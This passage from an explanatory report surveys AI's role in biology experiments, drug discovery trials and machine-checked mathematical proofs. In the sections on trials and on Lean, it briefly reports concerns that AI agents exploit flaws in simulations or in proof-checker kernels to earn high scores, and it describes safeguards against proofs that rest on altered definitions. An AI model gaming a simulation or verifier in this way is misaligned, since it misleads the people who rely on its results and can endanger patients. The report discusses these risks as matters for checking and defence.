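FutureHouse credits Robin with all the hypotheses, experimental plans and data analyses, and with the data figures in the paper's main text. Robin selected the biological mechanism as well as the candidates. Selecting the mechanism is a small part of problem choice, and Adam could not do it. However, people did the physical work for Robin, whereas Adam's robots ran its experiments.

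FutureHouse said nobody had proposed ripasudil for this disease before. Research published in 2015 had linked Rho kinases to macular degeneration through their effect on immune cells, so Robin, like Co-Scientist, seems to have extended a known connection. The evidence for ripasudil came from cells in a dish, which is far from showing that it preserves patients' sight.

### The enzyme system that 950 agents found

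On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced a result from its new molecular biology laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presents it as an autonomous discovery that needed "only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that researchers first noticed as an odd repeating pattern in DNA and later turned into a tool for editing genes.

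Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that Anthropic's scientists chose the target and told Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new reverse transcriptase systems. A reverse transcriptase is an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. For each task, one agent planned and ran the work while a second reviewed it, and the agents opened new tasks as they went. The search took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions with no human input. The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to review.

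One of those reports began as a digression, when an agent reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". According to Constantin, the agent then counted the copies, looked for a similar layout in known systems, and checked published papers before it wrote up the finding. The gene for the enzyme is in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, with a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 repeats beside it. Anthropic calls the arrangement ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

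Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that this matters because ordinary DNA search software sorts sequences by features people specified in advance, so it misses anomalies nobody thought to specify. A human expert can spot an anomaly but can't read billions of sequences. The ART agent was not told to look for repeats, and following them up was a small decision about what was worth studying.

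Anthropic's scientists did all the laboratory work to test the finding, and they found that the row of repeats produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from a virus that infects *Staphylococcus*, those RNAs made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. The team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs, and nobody knows what the system does for the virus.

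### Whether the agents discovered it

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had nicknamed them "jumbotrons" but had published nothing. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) notes that the team also used Claude regularly and had shared unpublished information with it. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on that information.

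Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) collects the replies. Anthropic said that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them. Nobody has produced evidence that the information leaked. Yoon and colleagues point to the session transcripts, in which the agent finds the repeats by reading the DNA, and to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. The agent could therefore plausibly have found the pattern without Mestre's data, though a transcript cannot show everything that influenced where the agent looked.

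A leak would matter a great deal, but the finding was not new to specialists. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, said that many researchers knew about these systems. Credit usually goes to whoever publishes first, which favours Anthropic, but that rule is less helpful for judging what AI can do, because a finding that people had already made cannot show that agents make discoveries that people have not. Penadés's case also involved a match with an unpublished human result, but that match was counted as a triumph for the AI, while this one was counted against the claim of discovery. In both cases the match is evidence that the system can reach an answer that specialists reach.

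Other critics accept that the agents noticed something but don't think that is enough. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a biologist's widely shared post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who reviewed the work before publication, called the finding "genuinely intriguing" but said it needed further investigation.

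The critics have the stronger argument about the word "discovery", and the agents' result is better described as a promising candidate. By the critics' standard, CRISPR's repeats were also not much of a discovery when researchers first saw them, and became one through later experiments.

Anthropic's accounts also differ on how much people contributed. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that its scientists' involvement was limited to the first prompt and the laboratory work. But its technical report describes a second phase in which the authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". People also reviewed the 19 reports, and choosing which to pursue is a form of correction.

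### Designing proteins for a fixed target

In another Anthropic project, with a larger sample of AI-generated candidates, two Claude models designed binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports hit rates above 20% across 15 targets, with little human involvement after the first prompt. The company puts the typical rate in the field at 10 to 15%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs.

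Success varied widely around that average, with 90% of designs working on some targets and none on others. Anthropic's scientists chose the targets, mostly ones researchers often use as benchmarks, so the model may do less well on obscure proteins. Even so, an outside measurement of many designs is better evidence than two drugs out of three. However, it tests a much narrower skill than Robin needed, because the question and the measure of success were fixed before the model started.

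### Closing the loop: GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots

People did the physical work in every case so far, but in February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company, reported an experiment in which robots did most of it. They aimed to make cell-free protein production cheaper. Biologists usually make a protein by growing cells that produce it. In the cell-free method, they break the cells open and mix the contents with DNA, energy sources and salts, and the mixture makes the protein in a few hours. The ingredients interact in complicated ways, so finding a cheap recipe takes many trials.

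GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model when the work began, designed batches of recipes for protein-making reactions. Software rejected designs that were badly specified or that the robots could not carry out. Ginkgo's automated laboratory then mixed the reactions and measured how much protein each one made, and the model used the results to design the next batch. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates over six rounds. Once people had given the model a computer, web access and relevant papers, it took three rounds to beat the best published result.

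The cost per gram of protein fell about 40%, from $698 to $422. The cost of reagents fell 57%, and the yield rose 27%. People prepared the reagents, loaded and unloaded the machines, and monitored the system.

This comes close to a closed loop, and GPT-5 went beyond filling in a grid by analysing the data and writing hypotheses about why some mixtures worked. But all the results are for one easily measured fluorescent protein in one cell-free system, and OpenAI said that other proteins remained to be tested. Success could also be scored automatically by an agreed measure, cost per gram, which leaves little room for the kind of dispute that followed A-Lab's "new" compounds or ART. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the model's ideas and how much from the capacity to try 36,000 recipes. Running a standard optimisation program on the same robots with the same budget would help separate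 the two.

### LabBench: reading results and choosing the next experiment

Most laboratory projects have no single number to improve. At each step, researchers look at the results so far and decide which experiment to run next. This is part of research taste, the skill of picking good problems, designing informative experiments and reading their results. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests this skill with 20 tasks built from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. An AI agent receives the records that existed at a decision point, without the laboratory's interpretation or decision, and must choose a next step. Each task has 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided, 406 in all.

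GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, while the other three agents scored between 18% and 30%. On average, the five agents met 47% of the criteria that asked them to identify something, such as what a measurement showed, and 21% of those that required choosing, committing or ranking. None met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

The largest group of criteria, 70 in total, concerned experimental design. The best agent, Opus 5.5, passed 9% of them, and Astra passed 3%. Each passed nearly half of the remaining criteria.

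In one task, a compound that kills cells also triggered an unusually strong early response in the NF-κB signalling pathway, but no experiment had tested whether the pathway caused the deaths or merely accompanied them. Four of the five agents designed the right experiment to settle this, but all four ranked it second. When Reilly and colleagues added advice to rank first the experiment that could distinguish cause from correlation, Astra's score on the task rose from 20% to 75%.

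Reilly and colleagues retried five decisions that every agent had got wrong, each time adding one sentence that pointed to evidence Astra already had. Astra then got all five right. They conclude that the models have the knowledge but don't reliably use it. That is probably right about the biology, but somebody who knew the answer wrote each hint, and knowing which consideration matters most is a large part of the skill in question. The hint about causes and bystanders is a general rule that a developer could put in every prompt. Other hints were specific to the agent's records, and an agent working alone would have no one to supply them.

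The scores should be read with some caution. Each agent ran only once per task, and the team reworked tasks that an AI solver found trivial, which lowers the scores. The criteria also treat the laboratory's decision as the right one, though another good biologist might have decided differently. The team works at Gamow Labs, which sells this kind of data to improve agents and so benefits if they look weak at the skill being tested. But the gap between identifying and choosing appears within the same tasks, so harder tasks alone would not explain it. The gap is also consistent with Cang's finding that models fitted equations well but chose poorly where to measure.

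### Who did which stage

The projects divide the work differently.

| Project | Problem choice | Candidate generation | Execution | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, liver fibrosis | Peltz | Co-Scientist, with Peltz as comparison | People | Tests on liver cells |
| Co-Scientist, gene transfer | Penadés's team | Co-Scientist | Penadés's team, beforehand | The team's unpublished experiments |
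| Robin | People chose the disease, Robin the mechanism | Robin | People | Cell tests, with analysis by Finch |
| ART | People chose the enzyme family, an agent followed the repeats | Claude | Claude for the computing, people for the bench work | Reviewing agents, then people; function unknown |
| Protein binders | People | Claude | Two outside firms | Binding measurements |
| OpenAI and Ginkgo | People | GPT-5 | Robots, with people handling reagents | Measured yield and cost |

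People chose the overall problem in every case. Robin and the ART agents made smaller choices within those problems, and these choices are the best signs so far that AI can do part of ideation in biology. LabBench suggests that such choices are still unreliable, so the person setting the direction has reason to look at the agent's second-ranked experiment too.

AI has taken over more of candidate generation than of any other step. Agents now supply most of the proposals in these projects, and some work. There is little evidence that agents beat experts outside protein design, where the samples are larger and the target is fixed.

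AI's ability to carry out the work depends on whether it happens in a computer. Claude searched a database for 21 hours without help, but a person still had to handle the viruses' genes in the laboratory. Ginkgo's robots show that machines can take over bench work when one standard procedure is repeated thousands of times. Robin's experiments changed from one round to the next, which makes them much harder to automate.

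Machines can already do the measuring and analysing involved in verification. People still had to decide whether a finding was new or important, and they disagreed. A-Lab's programs failed to recognise known compounds because the team had not given them earlier reports. The ART agent did search the literature, but the Copenhagen team, which had seen the repeats first, had not published its work.

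## AI-designed drugs in clinical trials

Co-Scientist and Robin proposed drugs that worked on cells in a dish. To become a medicine, a drug must also pass clinical trials in people, usually in three phases. In phase 1, researchers check the drug's safety and how the body absorbs and clears it in a small group, often of healthy volunteers. Phase 2 is the first real test of whether the drug helps patients. Phase 3 repeats that test on hundreds or thousands of patients, and regulators rely heavily on it when deciding whether to approve the drug.

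A well-run trial is a strict external check. Researchers assign patients at random to the drug or a placebo, and in a double-blind trial neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking which. The team also states in advance which measurement will decide the result.

The best-documented case is rentosertib, a drug from the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Untreated patients survive for a median of two to three years. Approved drugs slow the scarring but do not reverse it.

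### How software chose the target and designed the molecule

A drug's target is the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that the drug acts on. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico's PandaOmics software picked a target. The software combined genetic and molecular data from patients' tissue with maps of how proteins interact and text from publications, grant applications and clinical trials. It used several methods to rank genes by how promising they looked, then merged the rankings. To test the approach, the team trained the models on data from before a certain date and checked whether they could predict the targets that drug companies took up afterwards.

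People chose the disease, restricted the search to kinases (enzymes that switch other proteins on or off), and filtered for novelty and for how easily a small molecule could act on the protein. The software ranked a kinase called TNIK first. Biologists had already linked TNIK to several processes that drive scarring, but nobody had studied it as a target for IPF. The software therefore helped choose the problem, much as Robin did when it picked a mechanism. The novelty filter helps explain why the software picked a protein that others had overlooked.

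A second program, Chemistry42, generated the molecules. Other researchers had already published the structure of TNIK, so the team could choose a pocket on the protein and tell the software which part of it a molecule should bind. Chemists then made and tested some of the molecules. The early ones bound tightly, but they hardly dissolved, broke down quickly in liver preparations, and interfered with enzymes that process other drugs. Another round of optimisation dealt with these problems and produced rentosertib, which reduced scarring in mice and rats.

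Rentosertib blocks TNIK more strongly than any other kinase the team tested. At higher concentrations it also blocks several others, most of which have a role in fibrosis too. So even if the drug helps patients, that would not prove that the software identified the right target.

Insilico took about 18 months to go from choosing the target to naming a candidate for preclinical testing. Insilico Medicine (2026) puts the usual time at two and a half to four years, and *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* puts it at three to five. The company also reports that its projects now average 12 to 18 months and that it makes only 60 to 200 molecules for each. According to Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF*, rentosertib was first given to human volunteers 30 months after the project began. Conventional projects often take three to six years to get from target to phase 1, according to *AI in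 Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review of the field's setbacks.

### What the patients' lungs showed

After a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers, Insilico ran a phase 2a trial, a small early form of phase 2, in 71 patients at 22 sites in China. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that the researchers randomly assigned the patients to four roughly equal groups, which took a placebo, 30 mg of the drug once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day for 12 weeks. Patients continued their usual medicines.

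The trial mainly tested safety, and adverse events occurred at similar rates in all four groups. Less common events included liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium.

The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group, a difference of about 119 millilitres. *TechBio 3.0* gives about 80 millilitres as the smallest change that matters clinically. Insilico reports that the effect grew with the dose. A gain would go beyond what existing drugs do, which is only to slow the decline in lung capacity.

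But each group had only about 18 patients. An extra 500 millilitres in one patient's reading would raise the group's average by nearly 28 millilitres. Twelve weeks is also a short time in a disease that progresses over years, and lung capacity was not the trial's main measure. The result justified a larger trial but is weak evidence that the drug works.

Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico went straight to phase 3, skipping phase 2b, the mid-sized trial that companies often use to settle the dose. The phase 3 trial will compare once-daily rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had dosed the first patient, who cannot finish before September 2027. Patients who enrol later will finish after that.

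### Success rates by phase

The most quoted figures on whether AI improves a drug's odds of success in clinical trials come from a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues for the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. According to *Redefining drug discovery*, they found that 21 of the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed phase 1 by the end of 2023 had succeeded. That is 88%, compared with a historical rate of 40 to 65%. In phase 2, about 40% succeeded.

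Reviews from 2026 still rely on these figures. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* describes the phase 2 success rate as in line with the historical average. According to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, the data firm PitchBook uses a lower industry average of 29%, so the same 40% looks like an improvement. But PitchBook also counted only ten completed trials. If those are the phase 2 trials, four succeeded, and drugs with a true success rate of 29% would have at least four successes in ten trials about a third of the time.

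The phase 1 result is harder to attribute to chance. Even if the true success rate were 65%, the top of the historical range, the chance of 21 or more successes out of 24 would be only about 1 in 75. The sample is not random, though, and factors other than the software could explain the result. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely.

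A high phase 1 success rate is also weak evidence that the biological idea is right. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule itself, such as whether it is toxic at useful doses and how long it stays in the blood. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that phase 2 tests whether acting on the target protein helps people with the disease. A harmless, well-absorbed drug that blocks the wrong protein can pass phase 1 and then do nothing for patients. Laboratories can measure liver breakdown and solubility, the problems that Insilico's chemists fixed, before a trial, but tests on cells can't show whether blocking TNIK will keep an IPF patient breathing for longer.

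PitchBook suggests that the high phase 1 success rate may reflect better choice of targets. But if AI were much better at choosing targets, its advantage should show up most clearly in phase 2, and the advantage is smallest in that phase.

*Progress of AI-Driven Drug–Target Interaction Prediction and Lead Optimization* gives historical success rates of 52% in phase 1, 28.9% in phase 2 and 8.1% overall. If AI designed safer molecules that raised the phase 1 rate to 88%, and nothing else changed, the overall rate would rise to about 14%. Even if every drug passed phase 1, the overall rate would be under 16%. That increase would be worth a great deal of money to a drug company, but more than five in six drugs would still fail.

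Several AI drugs have failed for lack of benefit. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion's REC-994 showed limited efficacy, and that Exscientia stopped a programme after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of its type did not work well. But IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) reports that another Recursion drug, REC-4881, had positive results in late 2025 in an early trial for an inherited bowel condition.

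### Phase 3, approval and the meaning of "AI-discovered"

IntuitionLabs found that, as of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not fully approved any drug that AI had discovered or designed. Whether one has passed phase 3 depends on how such a drug is defined.

Zasocitinib is a candidate psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. In trials, about 30% of patients taking it had completely clear skin after 16 weeks (AJMC, 2025). A later phase 3 trial compared it directly with deucravacitinib, an approved pill that acts on the same protein, TYK2. At week 16, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had clear skin, against 13.9% on deucravacitinib (Stein Gold, *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, 2026). The FDA should decide on approval in mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026).

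Some media outlets called zasocitinib "AI-designed". IntuitionLabs traces it to work that Nimbus and Schrödinger began around 2016, using a physics-based method to calculate how changing a molecule affects how strongly it binds to a protein. Researchers already had good reason to target the protein TYK2, so the software improved the molecule but did not supply the biological idea. Stein Gold, who led the direct comparison, attributes the advantage partly to zasocitinib acting more selectively on TYK2. Good molecular design can therefore make a drug more effective as well as safer, at least when the target is already known to matter.

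If "AI-discovered" means that AI chose the target and designed the molecule, as with rentosertib, no drug has yet passed phase 3. If software-designed molecules for known targets count, zasocitinib has. The success rates above use a third definition, based on which company made the drug. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes the 2024 data as covering molecules from "artificial-intelligence-native companies", which PitchBook defines as those that use AI as a foundational technology. A molecule can therefore count even if chemists did most of the work on it, while an AI-designed molecule from a traditional drug company may not.

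MedCity News (2023) reported that a schizophrenia drug it called AI-discovered, from the Japanese company Sumitomo, had failed its phase 3 trials. Sumitomo attributed the failure to a strong response among patients on the placebo. Researchers could not have found that problem without giving the drug and the placebo to people.

### Why trials resist speeding up

Clinical development takes a median of 8.3 of the 10 to 15 years needed to bring a drug to market, according to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*. Insilico's fast start saved perhaps 1 to 3.5 years before the trials began. Rentosertib's patients must now take the drug for a year because the trial tests whether it slows scarring that progresses over years, and more computing power would not speed up that progression.

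Trials also need enough patients to separate a drug's effect from chance. For a measurement such as lung capacity, the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the groups. If 100 patients per group are enough to detect a difference of 100 millilitres, detecting 50 millilitres takes about 400. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that new drugs must beat an ever-growing set of existing treatments, which makes improvements harder to show. Recruitment problems often delay trials or end them early. The paper adds that AI could make this worse by producing highly targeted treatments, which would divide patients into ever smaller groups.

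A clinical trial cannot run entirely on a computer. Tomašev and colleagues argue that past medical records can show correlations but cannot reliably show what a new drug would cause, and that simulations are often too crude to replace experiments. They also warn that AI agents are good at exploiting flaws in a simulation to get a high score, a form of reward hacking. Regulators have good reason to want evidence from people, since a drug that does well in a flawed simulation could still harm patients.

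Money is another limit. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years despite better computational design, and Tomašev and colleagues identify clinical trials as a major cause.

AI can shorten some of the work around a trial. It can help find suitable patients and keep them enrolled, though Tomašev and colleagues expect limited gains where people distrust researchers or live far from a trial site. Insilico uses its inClinico software to predict trial outcomes, which could help a company drop weak candidates early or choose a better trial design. The newsletter Diving into Genetics and Genomics argues that AI is already useful for running trials, writing the statistical code for FDA submissions and monitoring drug safety, while its use in biology is "mostly still crawling".

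Ordinary decisions account for some of the speed of rentosertib's trials. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, that the company ran phase 2a in China because the country has many IPF patients and enrols them quickly. Skipping phase 2b also saved time, but it means the company is starting a year-long trial with evidence from only about 18 patients at the drug's most promising dose.

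## Mathematical proofs found and checked by machine

A computer can decide within hours whether a fully written-out proof is correct, whereas patients must take rentosertib for a year before anyone learns whether it works. Computers could check proofs long before AI could find ones that mathematicians wanted. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, then at Microsoft Research, completed a computer-checked proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring countries must differ. In 2012 his team did the same for the odd order theorem, a result in algebra whose original proof had filled an issue of a journal in 1963. In 2014 a team under Thomas Hales finished checking by computer his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. Referees had spent years on that proof and said they were only 99% certain of it.

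People found all three proofs and spent years rewriting each one in a language that a proof assistant could read. The software checked only whether each step followed from the earlier ones. Computers therefore took over part of verification in mathematics about twenty years before they took over much else.

AI then caught up quickly. In October 2025, according to the timeline on Lean's website, somebody resolved problem 707 on the mathematician Paul Erdős's list with a "vibe-coded" Lean proof, meaning that AI wrote the code from plain-language instructions. In June 2026, the best model got six or seven out of ten questions right in the second round of First Proof, a test of research-level mathematics (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). Five months later, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

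### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which mathematical statements and their proofs are both written as code. The mathematician Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that he uses Lean mainly because of Mathlib, a large library of Lean-checked mathematics that new proofs can build on.

A small example is the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. The formal statement, that no rational number q satisfies q × q = 2, takes one line. If such a q exists, it can be written as a fraction a/b in lowest terms. Then a² = 2b², so a² is even, and therefore a is even. Writing a as 2c gives 4c² = 2b², so b² = 2c² and b is even too. But a and b cannot both be even if the fraction is in lowest terms, so no such q exists.

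In Lean, the author must justify each of these steps with a rule or a fact from the library. A screenshot in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) shows this proof half-written. On the line meant to show that a and b have no common factor, the author has cited a library fact by name, and Lean has underlined it in red. A human reader would accept the step because every fraction in lowest terms has this property, but Lean accepts a step only if the code for it works exactly as written.

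Once every line works, Lean converts the proof into a long chain of elementary inferences and passes it to its kernel, a small program that checks each inference against a fixed set of rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. An author can leave a gap by typing "sorry" in place of a proof, but Lean lists the gap among the theorem's assumptions, where anyone can see it.

The kernel does not check whether the formal statement matches what the author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly types a condition that covers only even numbers both above and below 2. There are no such numbers, so the statement is trivially true and Lean will accept a very short proof. Subtler mistakes are easy to make. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so a formula that is right on paper can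 mean something else in code. The kernel also does not assess importance, and will accept a proof that 7 × 8 = 56 just as it will accept a proof that settles a famous problem.

Kernels can have bugs too. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, notes that Lean had a soundness bug, the kind that could let a false proof through, and that some people worry AI systems will exploit such flaws as a form of reward hacking. It recommends running several tests on AI-written Lean code before trusting it.

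### Programs that propose and programs that score

Before language models could write long proofs, researchers used them to find new mathematics by pairing them with automatic scorers. Google DeepMind's FunSearch asks a language model to write short programs, runs and scores each one, and shows the model the best programs to build on. Ding and colleagues describe its successor, AlphaEvolve, as a similar system that ranks evolving programs by task-specific tests. In one problem, FunSearch searched for the largest set of points in an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions along each axis, such that no three points lie on a line. Scoring each set by its number of points, it found one with 512, where the previous record was 496. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. The scorer takes over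 verification completely in these cases, but a person has to write it, and it works only for problems whose outcomes can be graded. Showing that a set of 513 points is impossible would still take a proof.

### The Riemann hypothesis: who did what

The zeta function is a formula that encodes the prime numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its non-trivial zeros, the inputs that matter for the primes, lie on the line with real part 1/2. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis, if true, gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and the hypothesis implies that the standard estimate of that number is wrong by only about 10¹², ignoring smaller factors.

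Anthropic had already asked Claude to work on the hypothesis in the summer of 2026. Claude did not prove it, but it found a new result about the zeta function and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Two of the company's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied how the work related to earlier research. Claude and another employee formalized the result in Lean.

The successful attempt took less than six weeks, according to Alpöge's timeline in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The timeline begins on 6 October, when OpenAI released an argument of a kind that goes back to the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov, and ends on 16 November.

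Stepanov's method, from around 1969, proves a simpler relative of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. It bounds the number of points of a certain kind by building a function that equals zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, so if it vanishes ten times over at each point, there can be at most ten points. This repeated vanishing, called multiplicity, makes the bound tight. The method achieves it by making the function's derivatives vanish at those points too. Whole numbers don't have derivatives, so number theorists had no obvious way to apply the same technique to them.

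Alpöge saw that OpenAI's argument was Stepanov's method without the multiplicity, and he looked for a way to put it back. In his account, quoted by Mowshowitz, he worked on combining two quite different ideas from a toy version of the problem, then guided the work to the matching situation in the full problem. Claude did most of the work from there. Among other things, it proposed a long chain of theta lifts, constructions that turn one highly symmetric function into another, with each lift standing in for one unit of multiplicity. For a weighted sum over the prime powers up to X, the proposed chain was about √X long, or about a thousand lifts when X is a million. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also said that he had little mastery of some of the theory the proof relies on.

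A person chose the problem, saw which idea in someone else's work could solve it, and picked the setting in which to try it. Claude supplied many of the later ideas and nearly all of the technical detail. The evidence for this is Alpöge's description and a timeline that Claude compiled for him, and he works for the company that makes Claude. A full log of the sessions would show more precisely who proposed what. In his account, the model contributed more of the ideas than in any of the biology cases, and the work started from an AI-generated argument.

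### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof on 20 November with a four-page note and no paper. A complete prose version came to more than 250,000 pages, and he published only the Lean code. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) puts the code at 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Reading it at one line per second, without sleep, would take more than six months.

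The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct, based on four tests from the Xena post.

The first test is whether the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is right. People wrote that statement before AI had proved anything about it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a project that added the theory of these functions to Mathlib, including a statement of the hypothesis. Experts in Lean and in number theory have since vetted the statement, which is short enough for a few specialists to check well.

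The communities then checked that the code compiled and that it proved the right statement. Dozens of people compiled it independently. Checking the statement was necessary because a long program can contain a theorem called "Riemann hypothesis" that rests on altered definitions. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement and an import of Mathlib, and two different tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

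The last test is whether the kernel could have accepted an invalid proof. The communities exported the raw proof as plain data, so that no hidden code in the source files could run, and ran it through Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers written in different programming languages. Two of those checkers have been formally proved, relative to standard set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof. A bug in Lean's kernel would not affect the other checkers, so all of them are very unlikely to accept the same invalid proof.

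Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, ran his own checks on the proof, which covers five theorems, including the generalised hypothesis for a wider family of functions. He confirmed that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas they depend on. He ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. That does not weaken the result much, because the kernels checked the proof and anyone can repeat the run with his published scripts.

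On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. A more readable edition has about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein's checks on the compact version included a five-hour run in which six kernels accepted the proof. Most of the original length was therefore unnecessary, and people using AI had found and removed the excess within five days.

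In this case, verification took about a day because people had spent years building Mathlib, agreeing on definitions and writing checkers, and because the question was famous and its statement was already in the library.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of the problems the model tried, and another 27% of the 372 as solved in special cases. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI stated that almost all the results came from one agent and one prompt.

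The results took an average of about three hours of computing each, and Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. One exception is the 199-page proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. OpenAI said it did not come from the standard procedure. The result falls far short of the Riemann hypothesis, but no one had previously excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width. In the example above, it limits the error in the count of primes below 10²⁴ to about 10²¹, whereas the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about 10¹².

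The papers had been checked to different degrees when they were released. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without Lean code "could have issues". According to Xena, about 45% of the papers had some Lean code. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three papers, none with Lean code, over a sign error. Leech and colleagues add that 14 others needed repairs, which they call normal at the frontier of mathematics. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low number, but it counts only errors found in the first few days, when few people could have read many of the papers.

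The Lean code published with a paper does not always cover the paper's main theorem. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on Mastodon, quotes Xena's finding that of 290 theorems with Lean code, around 38 have code that "does not even state, let alone prove," the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper offers a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, and it seems to have published whatever formal code was ready. But readers who see Lean code with a paper could easily assume that the whole paper has been checked.

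### What the checking demands of people

To check a result with complete Lean code, a reader mostly has to confirm that the formal statement matches the one in the paper. For the zeta result, Leech and colleagues point out that the statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, so there is little room for a trick. Problems that need new definitions take longer because an expert must also check each definition. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena noted that people had still not systematically run the recommended tests on the release.

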